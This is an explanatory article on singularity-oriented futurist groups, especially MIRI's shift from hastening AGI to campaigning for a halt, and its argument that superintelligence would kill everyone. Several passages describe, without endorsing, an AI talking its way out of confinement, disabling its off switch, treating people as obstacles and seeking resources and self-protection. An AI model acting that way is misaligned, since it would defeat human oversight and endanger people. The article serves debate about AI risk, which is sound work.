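# Singularity-oriented futurist organisations and whether they think AGI is dangerous

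## What do these organisations mean by the Singularity, and what do they disagree about?

Singularity-oriented futurist organisations are a small set of institutes, associations and companies whose members expect people to build machines smarter than themselves, usually within a few decades. Since the 1980s these groups have argued about whether to welcome such machines, fear them or keep anyone from building them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013 and now wants AI development to stop. SingularityNET, led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is a network that aims to build general AI in the open, with no single owner. Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil co-founded, teaches executives about fast-moving technology. Humanity+ is an international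 association of transhumanists. The Foresight Institute, the oldest of these organisations, initially focused on nanotechnology.

The people involved mostly know one another. About 600 of them came to the Singularity Institute's second annual summit in San Francisco in September 2007. The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) covered it in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* for *Reason*. Kurzweil, Goertzel and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky took part, as did James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots.

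*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) separates the question of whether general AI will transform society from the question of whether that transformation will help or harm. The singularity groups disagree about the second question, which arises only if the answer to the first is yes. They all answer yes to the first, unlike sceptics who doubt that AI can live up to such expectations. Fast progress in AI strengthens the groups' shared case against the sceptics, but it does not show which group is right about the outcome.

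### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. Researchers have not settled how to tell when a system has reached that point. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. By this measure, the systems of 2024 and 2025 were "jagged", as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) puts it, with strong knowledge but severe deficits in basics such as storing long-term memories. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not really general either.

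Some disputes over whether AGI has arrived are therefore disputes about how to measure it. MIRI's researchers think the choice of measure doesn't matter much. In *The Problem*, a long 2025 statement of the institute's position, they expect weak AIs to have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range, with no long pause at the human level.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind running very fast, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years would produce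 any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weakly superhuman kind.

The Singularity, in the broadest sense, is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster or more deeply than people can foresee. A singularitarian is someone who expects this and works to make it happen well. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the online community that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, Mark Plus coined the word, Yudkowsky gave it an activist meaning, and others, including Kurzweil, later used it without Yudkowsky's specific principles. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who finds the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and works towards it, so believing that it will happen is not enough. The definition also excludes people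 who want a purely private Singularity, such as someone who hopes to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind. By that definition, a group campaigning to halt AI could qualify only if it wanted superintelligence later or by another route.

Transhumanism covers more than AI. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits, including superintelligent AI, life extension, memory enhancement and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Nick Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* describes the hope that people will eventually become "posthuman", with vastly greater capacities than present humans have. Transhumanists can still dread AGI, and people can want AGI for ordinary economic reasons without any interest in life extension.

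### Three meanings of "Singularity"

In September 2007 Yudkowsky, annoyed at hearing several different theories under one name, sorted them into three schools in an essay that MIRI (2007) first published on its blog. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims support one another, he argued, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another, and the differences matter a good deal for what a person should fear.

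The core claim of **accelerating change** is that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. Kurzweil is the chief advocate. According to Fisher and Severini, he reasons that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a successor takes over as it flattens, each new curve is steeper than the last, and the sum of them stays exponential. He expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s and describes it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

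The danger looks manageable in this picture for two reasons. Smooth progress gives people years to see trouble coming, and humans would not face a separate group of machines because, in Bailey's summary of Kurzweil's view, they add so much computing to themselves that they become the superintelligent AIs. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, objected at the summit that many things do not accelerate. World output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered that he meant information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality, since an Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977 and a far better iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. His point about prices is fair, but his answer limits the theory to information technology. Exponential growth in computing does not show that laws, institutions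 or safety research will speed up to match, and the view that the danger is manageable depends on something like that.

Vinge's **event horizon** school argues that humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for all of history, and that a world with something cleverer in it will differ in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as Deep Blue. Vinge calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded".

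Taken strictly, the event-horizon view rules out confident predictions of either doom or safety. Vinge, who did not take it so strictly, thought the aftermath might be "pretty bad", listed human extinction as one possibility, and argued that neither confinement nor built-in rules would keep a machine safe. A machine that thought a million times faster than its jailers would surely, over some years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine weaker, and competitors would build the stronger one without them. MIRI's researchers, who do predict doom, deny that ignorance of the outcome makes the odds even. They argue in *The Problem* that not knowing which lottery ticket you hold does not give you a 50% chance of winning, because most tickets lose. This seems right as far as it goes, since a beginner who cannot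 foresee a chess engine's moves can still foresee that it will win. But the reply depends on a further argument that most possible goals for an AI would be fatal to humans, which someone who holds the event-horizon view strictly could dispute.

**The intelligence explosion.** This meaning comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky's strong version, in the 2007 essay, compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Accelerating growth requires an average above one. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies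 out. If it is 1.1, the total reaches about 1,280 after fifty rounds, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit.

An explosion of this kind could be a hard takeoff, one too fast for people to correct its course. This alarms the school's later members because, without time for a second attempt, the first system's goals have to be right. But people can accept the mechanism without sharing the alarm. Good opens the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his best-known sentence, he calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge complained that Good never followed up the disturbing side of his idea. Enthusiasts and alarmists have read the same argument ever since, but they disagree about how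 much weight to give the condition that the machine be docile.

More recently, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes runaway progress in software alone, in software and chip design, and in the whole chain, including chip factories. Software has the shortest delays and factories the longest, so someone who thinks the explosion will require new factories can expect more warning than someone who thinks software is enough.

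The strong claims conflict most clearly over a forecast for 2099. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of components on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who holds that no such forecast is possible. They also contradict Yudkowsky, who holds that progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve. Looser uses of the term persist. Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories, and Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* equates the Singularity with the emergence of AGI and the accompanying change in the human condition. That definition usefully leaves open whether the result is good, but it omits the mechanism, and with it most of what would help anyone decide.

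### Five claims about danger

"Does this group think AGI is dangerous?" sounds like one question. People who ask it usually run together at least five claims:

- AGI could be catastrophic.
- AGI will probably be catastrophic by default, that is, unless people take unusual steps to prevent it.
- AGI would be malevolent.
- Careful building can make AGI safe.
- It would be bad for machines to replace humanity.

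Almost everyone in these circles, including the enthusiasts, accepts that AGI could be catastrophic. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) warns of realistic scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks (risks of extinction or something comparably final). The board of Humanity+ adopted a version of the text in March 2009. Readers can therefore infer very little about which side someone is on from a statement that disaster is possible.

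The organisations disagree about whether advanced AGI would lead to human extinction by default. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a post that IEET also carried, used the name "Scary Idea" for the view that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". He stressed that this goes far beyond calling AGI a potential existential risk, and complained that he could not find a clear written argument for it. MIRI has since published a lengthy one, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively. There are views between these two positions. A person who put the chance at 10 per cent would reject the Scary Idea but might still reasonably want the work to stop.

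The groups that expect the worst from AGI fear that it will be indifferent to people, and hardly anyone claims that it will be malevolent. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which dies even though the builders have nothing against it. Yudkowsky had already made this point in *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes superintelligences with "no particular reason to be fond of humanity" and humans ending up as "spare atoms". At the 2007 summit, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used economics to reach a similar conclusion. He argued that a self-improving AI would tend to use resources efficiently, protect itself, acquire more resources and look for new possibilities, and that the drive to acquire is enough to make it a dangerous competitor even without ill will. On this view, leaving malice out of an AI is not enough, because it will still be indifferent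 unless developers manage to give it concern for people.

Judging from Bailey's account, the liveliest subject at that summit was whether AGI can be made safe by building it carefully. Omohundro wanted to teach AIs the highest human values. J. Storrs Hall, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, wanted AIs to have something like a conscience rather than fixed rules, and wanted their code to be open source so that outsiders could inspect it. Goertzel planned to raise AI "babies" in virtual worlds, where users would play with and teach them. The Singularity Institute aimed for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI designed from the start to have goals that are good for humans.

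MIRI still allows that safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but its researchers think the work could take several generations and that companies will not wait that long. Its disagreement with those companies is therefore largely about time, which a yes or no answer to "can it be made safe?" would hide. Policy also depends heavily on how soon people think the problem can be solved. Bailey, convinced that nobody could permanently stop people from building AI in secret, concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute built it first. Without the hope of a solution soon, the same fear leads to a campaign for a worldwide halt.

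Whether it would be bad for superintelligences to replace humanity is a question of values, which no experiment will settle. Yudkowsky left it open in 2000, writing that if superintelligences did away with humanity, perhaps they would be right, and people who understood the matter well enough would agree. His definition of a singularitarian included people who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity and move on to better things, provided they accepted that it would exterminate them too. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis later used the name Cosmists for people who would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction.

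Change by consent is a less clear case, somewhere between that and plain opposition. Goertzel's phrase was an "involuntary" end. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) agreed that involuntary death is bad and that humans could possibly be enhanced by merging them with technology. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute at the time. If everyone alive in 2045 chose to merge with machines, Kurzweil would count that as humanity's success, but a critic might count it as humanity's replacement.

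### The organisations in order

The positions in the table range from stopping AI development, through regulating it or proceeding carefully, to building AI even if it replaces humanity.

| Organisation | Began | Founders | Present status | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian and Sabine Atkins | Non-profit; public outreach and research on AI governance | Stop AI development until someone solves alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) |
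| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) | 2004 | Nick Bostrom, James Hughes | Non-profit think tank | Regulate powerful technologies and share their benefits |
| Foresight Institute | 1986 | Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson | Non-profit; grants, prizes and workshops | Build carefully, with safety and security work alongside |
| Humanity+ | 1998, as the World Transhumanist Association | Nick Bostrom, David Pearce | Non-profit membership association | Pursue human enhancement and treat existential risk as urgent |
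| Singularity University | 2008 | Ray Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis | Company; executive education | Build, and manage the dangers along the way |
| Extropy Institute | Early 1990s | Max More, Tom Morrow | Closed in 2006 | Trust progress and free experiment over restriction |
| SingularityNET | 2017 | Ben Goertzel and colleagues | Decentralised AI network | Build AGI in the open; stopping is the greater risk |
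| Cosmists | 2000s | Hugo de Garis named the camp | A camp with no organisation behind it | Build godlike machines even at the risk of extinction |

Arranging these groups along a single line is crude, because the line shows what people want done but not why. Someone may favour building AGI because they think disaster is unlikely, because they think it is likely but expect a rival to build AGI anyway, or because they would not much mind being replaced. Vinge is hard to place on the line at all. He feared the outcome but thought prohibition useless, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first, so he recommended strengthening human intelligence with computers as another way to reach the Singularity.

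The order also shows the organisations' positions at only one point in time. MIRI sits at the "stop" end, but according to its own history, its founders set it up to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which in 2000 would have put it near the bottom of the table. Giving an association a single row also hides differences among its members. The 22 people who wrote the Transhumanist Declaration included Max More, whose Extropy Institute was about as hopeful about technology as any group here, and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a great deal to spread fear of superintelligent AI.

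## How did the Singularity Institute turn from hastening AGI to opposing it?

The founders of the Singularity Institute were in a hurry to build AGI because they feared nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, posted almost seven months before the institute existed, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, so people needed a smarter-than-human mind in place before nanotechnological war became possible. He defined success as at least one transhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. His target date was 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better.

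The mind was to come from a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky didn't think any single team could afford to write one. He proposed releasing the core design as open-source software and using it first to help programmers find bugs. If it cut the cost of software, companies would adopt it, an industry would form around it, and outside programmers would improve it for their own reasons. A small non-profit would pay for the first prototype and the final stage, which might require renting supercomputers.

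In early 2000 almost anyone was welcome to help build AGI, and Yudkowsky mainly wanted everyone else to keep out of the way. He hoped for rich backers in Silicon Valley and "no interference from politicians". He said supporters should "be prepared to move against attempts to regulate the development of AI", or evade the rules if they passed, and he noted that some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. The seed AI would improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". He saw little risk in leaving that decision to the AI, because he had reasoned that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths that exist, and that nobody had anything to lose if there were none.

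Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the institute on 27 July 2000. Its early documents include both speed and safety among its aims. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology with references, the purpose on the institute's first tax return was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In a 2001 notice carried in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute said it would "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first transhuman AI, and that it was also starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

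By then Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source industry from his plan. He explained in a note added after July 2000 that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and that a private research team, the institute's own, would design it. Outsiders could donate or, if they had their own AI project, make it Friendly.

### The decision to stop

If "Friendly" was there from the start, adding the word can't have been the turning point. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the change to late 2002, when he asked himself what the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would really have done and knew he "had to stop."

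He had accepted before then that an AI's goals needed attention, but he compares his younger self to a teenager who agrees that car accidents kill people and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had believed that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but that if humanity survived to reach the Singularity, the result would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had no real sense that a well-meaning project, run by the best people available, could fail and kill everyone.

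He concluded from this that builders of AGI had the burden of proof backwards when they told him they didn't *know* their design couldn't work. Not knowing that a design will fail doesn't make it more likely to succeed, a point MIRI's researchers later made by comparison with a lottery. People who don't understand the rules also can't estimate the penalty for breaking them. He decided that the only policy that would have saved him in 1997 was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

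Yudkowsky wrote this account of his change of mind six years afterwards, so it deserves some caution, but the dates in Timelines fit it. The institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it was developing for its AI, in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that he needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

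Yudkowsky had not turned against AGI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would put up at least $100 million a year, but that nobody was doing so and computers kept getting faster. He therefore still planned to build AI, after solving the safety problem. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should, roughly, work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that.

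Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on the 2008 essay. He wrote that someone who tries to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design will probably miss important things, and that solving it will take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful team is unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that safety can't be added to a finished machine. He saw Friendly AI research as AGI research that excluded unstable designs, and he thought builders who talked about losing the race had stopped looking at the problem itself. Legg said this didn't answer his point that a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If that group came second, he argued, its work would probably not affect the future.

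Legg seems right about this, and his objection explains much of what the institute did later. A team that insists on solving safety first must either be faster than everyone else, hand its solution to whoever is faster, or get everyone else to stop. Over the following fifteen years, the institute moved from the first of these strategies to the second, and then to the third.

The institute's official purpose also changed, though more slowly than Yudkowsky's views. The wordings up to 2015 come from the tax returns that Timelines cites, and the last is the mission statement from MIRI's (2024) end-of-year update.

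| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and to improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology |
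| 2013–2015 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, publicity and advice, and by building one "as necessary" |
| 2024 | To address "the most serious hazards posed by smarter-than-human artificial intelligence" |

### The Summit years and Karnofsky's critique

Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004, turned a project that had existed mostly on mailing lists into a public organisation. He moved it from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and started the Singularity Summit, which first met at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The Summit then ran every year until October 2012, in the Bay Area and New York. Its speakers included both AGI enthusiasts and people worried about AGI, and for a while the institute included both too. Goertzel became director of research, and in 2008 a grant from the institute helped to start his open-source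 AGI project, OpenCog, more than five years after the institute's co-founder had decided that he was not ready to write AGI code.

Emerson left in early 2009 and Michael Vassar became president. Under Vassar the institute focused on finding and training people. Yudkowsky started LessWrong that February, and the institute described the site as a key place to recruit for its new visiting fellows programme. It gave OpenCog less weight, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That June, *Singularity Summit* (2010), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far surpasses human abilities, a description that would not have fitted the 2000 plan. The institute still hoped to solve the problem itself, and it now asked outsiders to learn to reason well, to give money and, if they were good enough, to join.

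On 11 May 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He thought that even if the institute wrote down a goal it believed to be Friendly, giving that goal to a very powerful AI would be extremely dangerous, since a single mistake in the theory could be fatal and nobody could test the theory safely beforehand. He preferred AI that works as a tool, which calculates an answer and shows it to a person, much as Google Maps suggests a route to a driver. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent that acts on its own conclusions. He also doubted the organisation, which seemed to him to think very highly of its own rationality despite having achieved little.

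Yudkowsky replied for the institute on the question of tools. He argued that a tool powerful enough to matter would have to search through possible plans and rank them, and that a person who carries out a plan they can't check is exposed to the same errors as someone who lets the machine act. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, responded to the complaints about management and conceded a good deal. He volunteered that there had been "so little monitoring of funds that $118k was stolen" before anyone noticed. Two former employees had taken the money. An intern uncovered the theft in 2009, and the institute later won judgments against both employees. Yudkowsky welcomed the post as only "the second attempt to mount informed criticism" of the institute, after a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

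Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about tools, because a human who can't judge a tool's advice isn't much of a safeguard. But Karnofsky's worry about the plan has held up well in one respect, since MIRI's leaders now think nobody, themselves included, is in a position to build a superintelligence safely.

Muehlhauser was already making the institute look more like a research organisation. In December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had acquired the Summit, and the institute also sold its name and web address. Joshua Fox, a supporter, approved and called the conference "more SU-like than SI-like". Singularity University did not continue the event's old tradition. On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky complains on his website that the word "Singularity" has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations"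 since the early days, and says that his kind of Singularity has little to do with Moore's law.

### From mathematics to a campaign for a halt

In April 2013 Muehlhauser said that MIRI would do less public outreach and more of the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its researchers then feared that someone would build a superintelligence before anyone had a theory of how to give it goals and keep them stable, and MIRI meant to supply that theory. Between 2012 and 2017 it ran many workshops for people with the right mathematical training. Nate Soares first attended one in December 2013 and took over from Muehlhauser in 2015. *Logical Induction* (2016), a typical paper from this work, describes how a reasoner can give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved.

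It was less clear who would use the theory. In its 2013 statement of purpose, MIRI committed to advising other researchers but kept the option of building the AI itself.

The research did not go well enough. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, gave MIRI money in 2016 despite "strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed". But a machine-learning researcher's very positive review of *Logical Induction* helped MIRI get a larger grant the next year. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, which made its progress hard for outsiders to judge. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, reported that the lines of research begun in 2017 had moved slowly and that MIRI needed to change course.

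On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or survive, so people should help it die with a little more dignity. He defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival. When the chance is very small, doubling it adds about one bit, whether it goes from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. People with no real hope of saving the world therefore always have a reason to keep working, because they can earn as much dignity as people with a fair chance. He also used the idea to argue against desperate schemes, which he thought people talk themselves into by pretending the odds are better than they are. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers could take it as a joke if they needed to, and he was coy about whether they should. He published *AGI Ruin: A List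 of Lethalities* that June without this ambiguity.

The institute had no solution to use itself or give to others, so the only option left was to stop everyone. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had been working out how to evade regulation, wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as methods improved, and "no exceptions for governments and militaries". He said in the article that he did not expect this to happen.

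Bourgon became chief executive that spring, with Soares as president and Yudkowsky as chair of the board. The new leadership made the halt official policy. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the staff as "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time". They had become somewhat more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority.

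The work changed accordingly. A new technical governance team sent advice to American agencies and the United Nations on matters such as the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The communications staff planned a website, a book for general readers and a detailed online reference, and decided against grassroots campaigning and demonstrations of what AI can do. In June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which had carried on the older mathematical work, left to continue independently.

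A halt only gives people more time, so its value depends on how they use it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a few years of extra alignment research to be enough and puts more hope in enhancing human intelligence, which he had wanted someone to fund in 2002. A reader of MIRI's (2024) strategy post on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to divide effort between pushing for a halt and speeding up enhancement directly. The answer depends on whether enhancement could arrive before superintelligence without a halt, and someone who expects superintelligence soon will think it couldn't.

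Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. That year MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019, having skipped one planned for 2024 because it had just over two years of reserves. One commenter on the appeal (MIRI, 2025) pressed the staff for concrete reasons why a donor who cares about effectiveness should choose MIRI over other organisations. As of 2026, MIRI works on public outreach and AI governance. It holds that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and it asks outsiders to push their governments for an international halt.

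### Did Yudkowsky waver?

Goertzel, who has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, thinks this history is more a contradiction than a development. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to the 2025 book, he accuses Yudkowsky of swinging for decades between "only I can build safe AGI" and "anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone".

Goertzel's best evidence is his memory of a visit Yudkowsky made in 2000 to Webmind, Goertzel's company in New York. Yudkowsky came to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety, but he also showed Goertzel Flare, the language he was designing in order to build AGI himself. Goertzel is recalling this a quarter of a century later, but his account fits the documents. The institute meant to produce the first transhuman AI while urging caution on its competitors, who could fairly ask why it should be the one to build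 it. Goertzel didn't hold this against the work at the time. *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's 2001 treatise, includes an endorsement from him calling it the most intelligent writing about AI that he had read in many years.

The charge of swinging back and forth is weaker. The record shows movement in one direction, from building AGI fast, to solving safety before building it, to trying to stop everyone from building it. The two claims also don't contradict each other when their conditions are included. From late 2002 Yudkowsky held that anyone who built AGI without solving Friendliness would probably cause a disaster, and that his own group might solve it. By 2022 he had given up on solving it in time, so his warning applied to every builder, including him, and not just to careless ones. Goertzel's wording also overstates the current claim. As a commenter under his essay pointed out,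 the book's thesis covers superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current technologies", which leaves room for a safe one built some other way.

"Only I" is also an exaggeration, since the institute was urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI as early as 2001, but it captures an attitude. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky challenged readers to name anyone else who intended to build AGI, admitted they didn't yet know how, and was working on the missing piece. Goertzel replied in the comments that this was simply theoretical AI research, which a sizeable part of the academic field already did.

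Yudkowsky's confidence, which has stayed high while his conclusions have changed, is a better ground for complaint than his inconsistency. In 2008 a reader signing as Cormac asked how far such large past failures had lowered Yudkowsky's trust in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more fully that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone and devised many of the original arguments, and later had doubts about the essay's overall claim on how far people should defer to him. The track record is a fair reason not to take his probabilities on trust. It weakens the argument that made him stop in 2002 much less, because that argument requires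 no forecast of when AGI will arrive, only the premise that most ways of building it would go wrong.

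## Why does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence to kill everyone?

MIRI's argument has five steps. AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. AI far above that level will pursue goals. If developers build it with anything like present methods, those goals will probably be the wrong ones. An AI that capable will kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. Governments can still prevent this by stopping anyone from building it. MIRI's researchers give the steps in this order in *The Problem*, published on the institute's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which uses parables and a fictional AI takeover and has a long online supplement.

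An argument with several steps can fail at any of them. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with about a 41 per cent chance that all four hold. To reach 90 per cent, the steps have to average about 97 per cent each. This is a good reason to doubt MIRI's confidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. The blogger Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* (2025) of Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks people who combine doubts in this way will still find it hard to put the chance of disaster within a decade below 5 or 10 per cent. His own estimate of the overall risk is under 25 per cent.

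### Above the human level

MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI to stall at the level of the best human scientists. Human brains could not grow much larger because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, but engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI's favourite example is the board game Go, in which programs went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and no records of human play, and surpassed every human player in three days.

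Few people who follow AI closely deny that machines can surpass humans. They disagree more about how long it will take. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outdoes people as soon as it can do something at all, or very soon afterwards. When MIRI posted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter objected that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming, and true of Go only if "doing Go" means beating a leading professional. A defender of the essay admitted that the passage was hyperbolic and suggested saying instead that people usually can't compete within a handful of years of AI reaching the professional level. The critic replied that this correction changes the argument, because people would then have several years to use roughly human-level AIs before wildly superhuman ones existed. The critic thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely.

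Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at greater length about speed on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-foom debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the example of gears making steam engines possible, and steam engines making railways possible. If AI develops like this, every project depends on tools that others have made, and no project gets far enough ahead to take over.

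Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about whether intelligence is mostly content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, or mostly architecture, meaning the general design of the mind. If it is mostly content, an AI has to build up or borrow that stock piece by piece, but if it is mostly architecture, a few good ideas could make a sudden difference. They were still arguing in 2017, when Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his view and Hanson questioned how much a system for one game could show about general intelligence.

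Large language models partly support both views. They run on a fairly simple general design, as Yudkowsky expected, but they needed an enormous amount of human writing to become useful, which fits Hanson's view. Hanson has been closer on the speed of progress so far. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's September 2025 review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, cites Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein. AI has already spent years in that range. A sudden jump could still come later, when AIs do most of the research on AI, which is when Yudkowsky's mechanism would matter most.

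### Goals without feelings

MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to pursue goals because they think solving a long, difficult problem is nearly the same as pursuing a goal. Plans keep going wrong, so anything that completes a project lasting years has to notice obstacles, find ways around them and keep going. Their example is Stockfish, the leading chess program. It has no feelings about winning, but it plays to win and changes its tactics whenever its opponent gets in the way. They add that people who find chatbots aimless also tend to find them bad at long projects, and that these are probably the same weakness. AI companies are working to remove it, since customers will pay for AI that can finish a long job.

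An AI that gets around obstacles will treat people as obstacles when they interfere. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, it will treat a person in the way as it would a wall. A decade earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit that works on extreme risks, had similarly warned that a sufficiently intelligent machine with a task and no moral sense would disable its off switch, because someone might press it before the task was done. The machine would do this even without a survival instinct, once it worked out that it couldn't finish the task while it was off.

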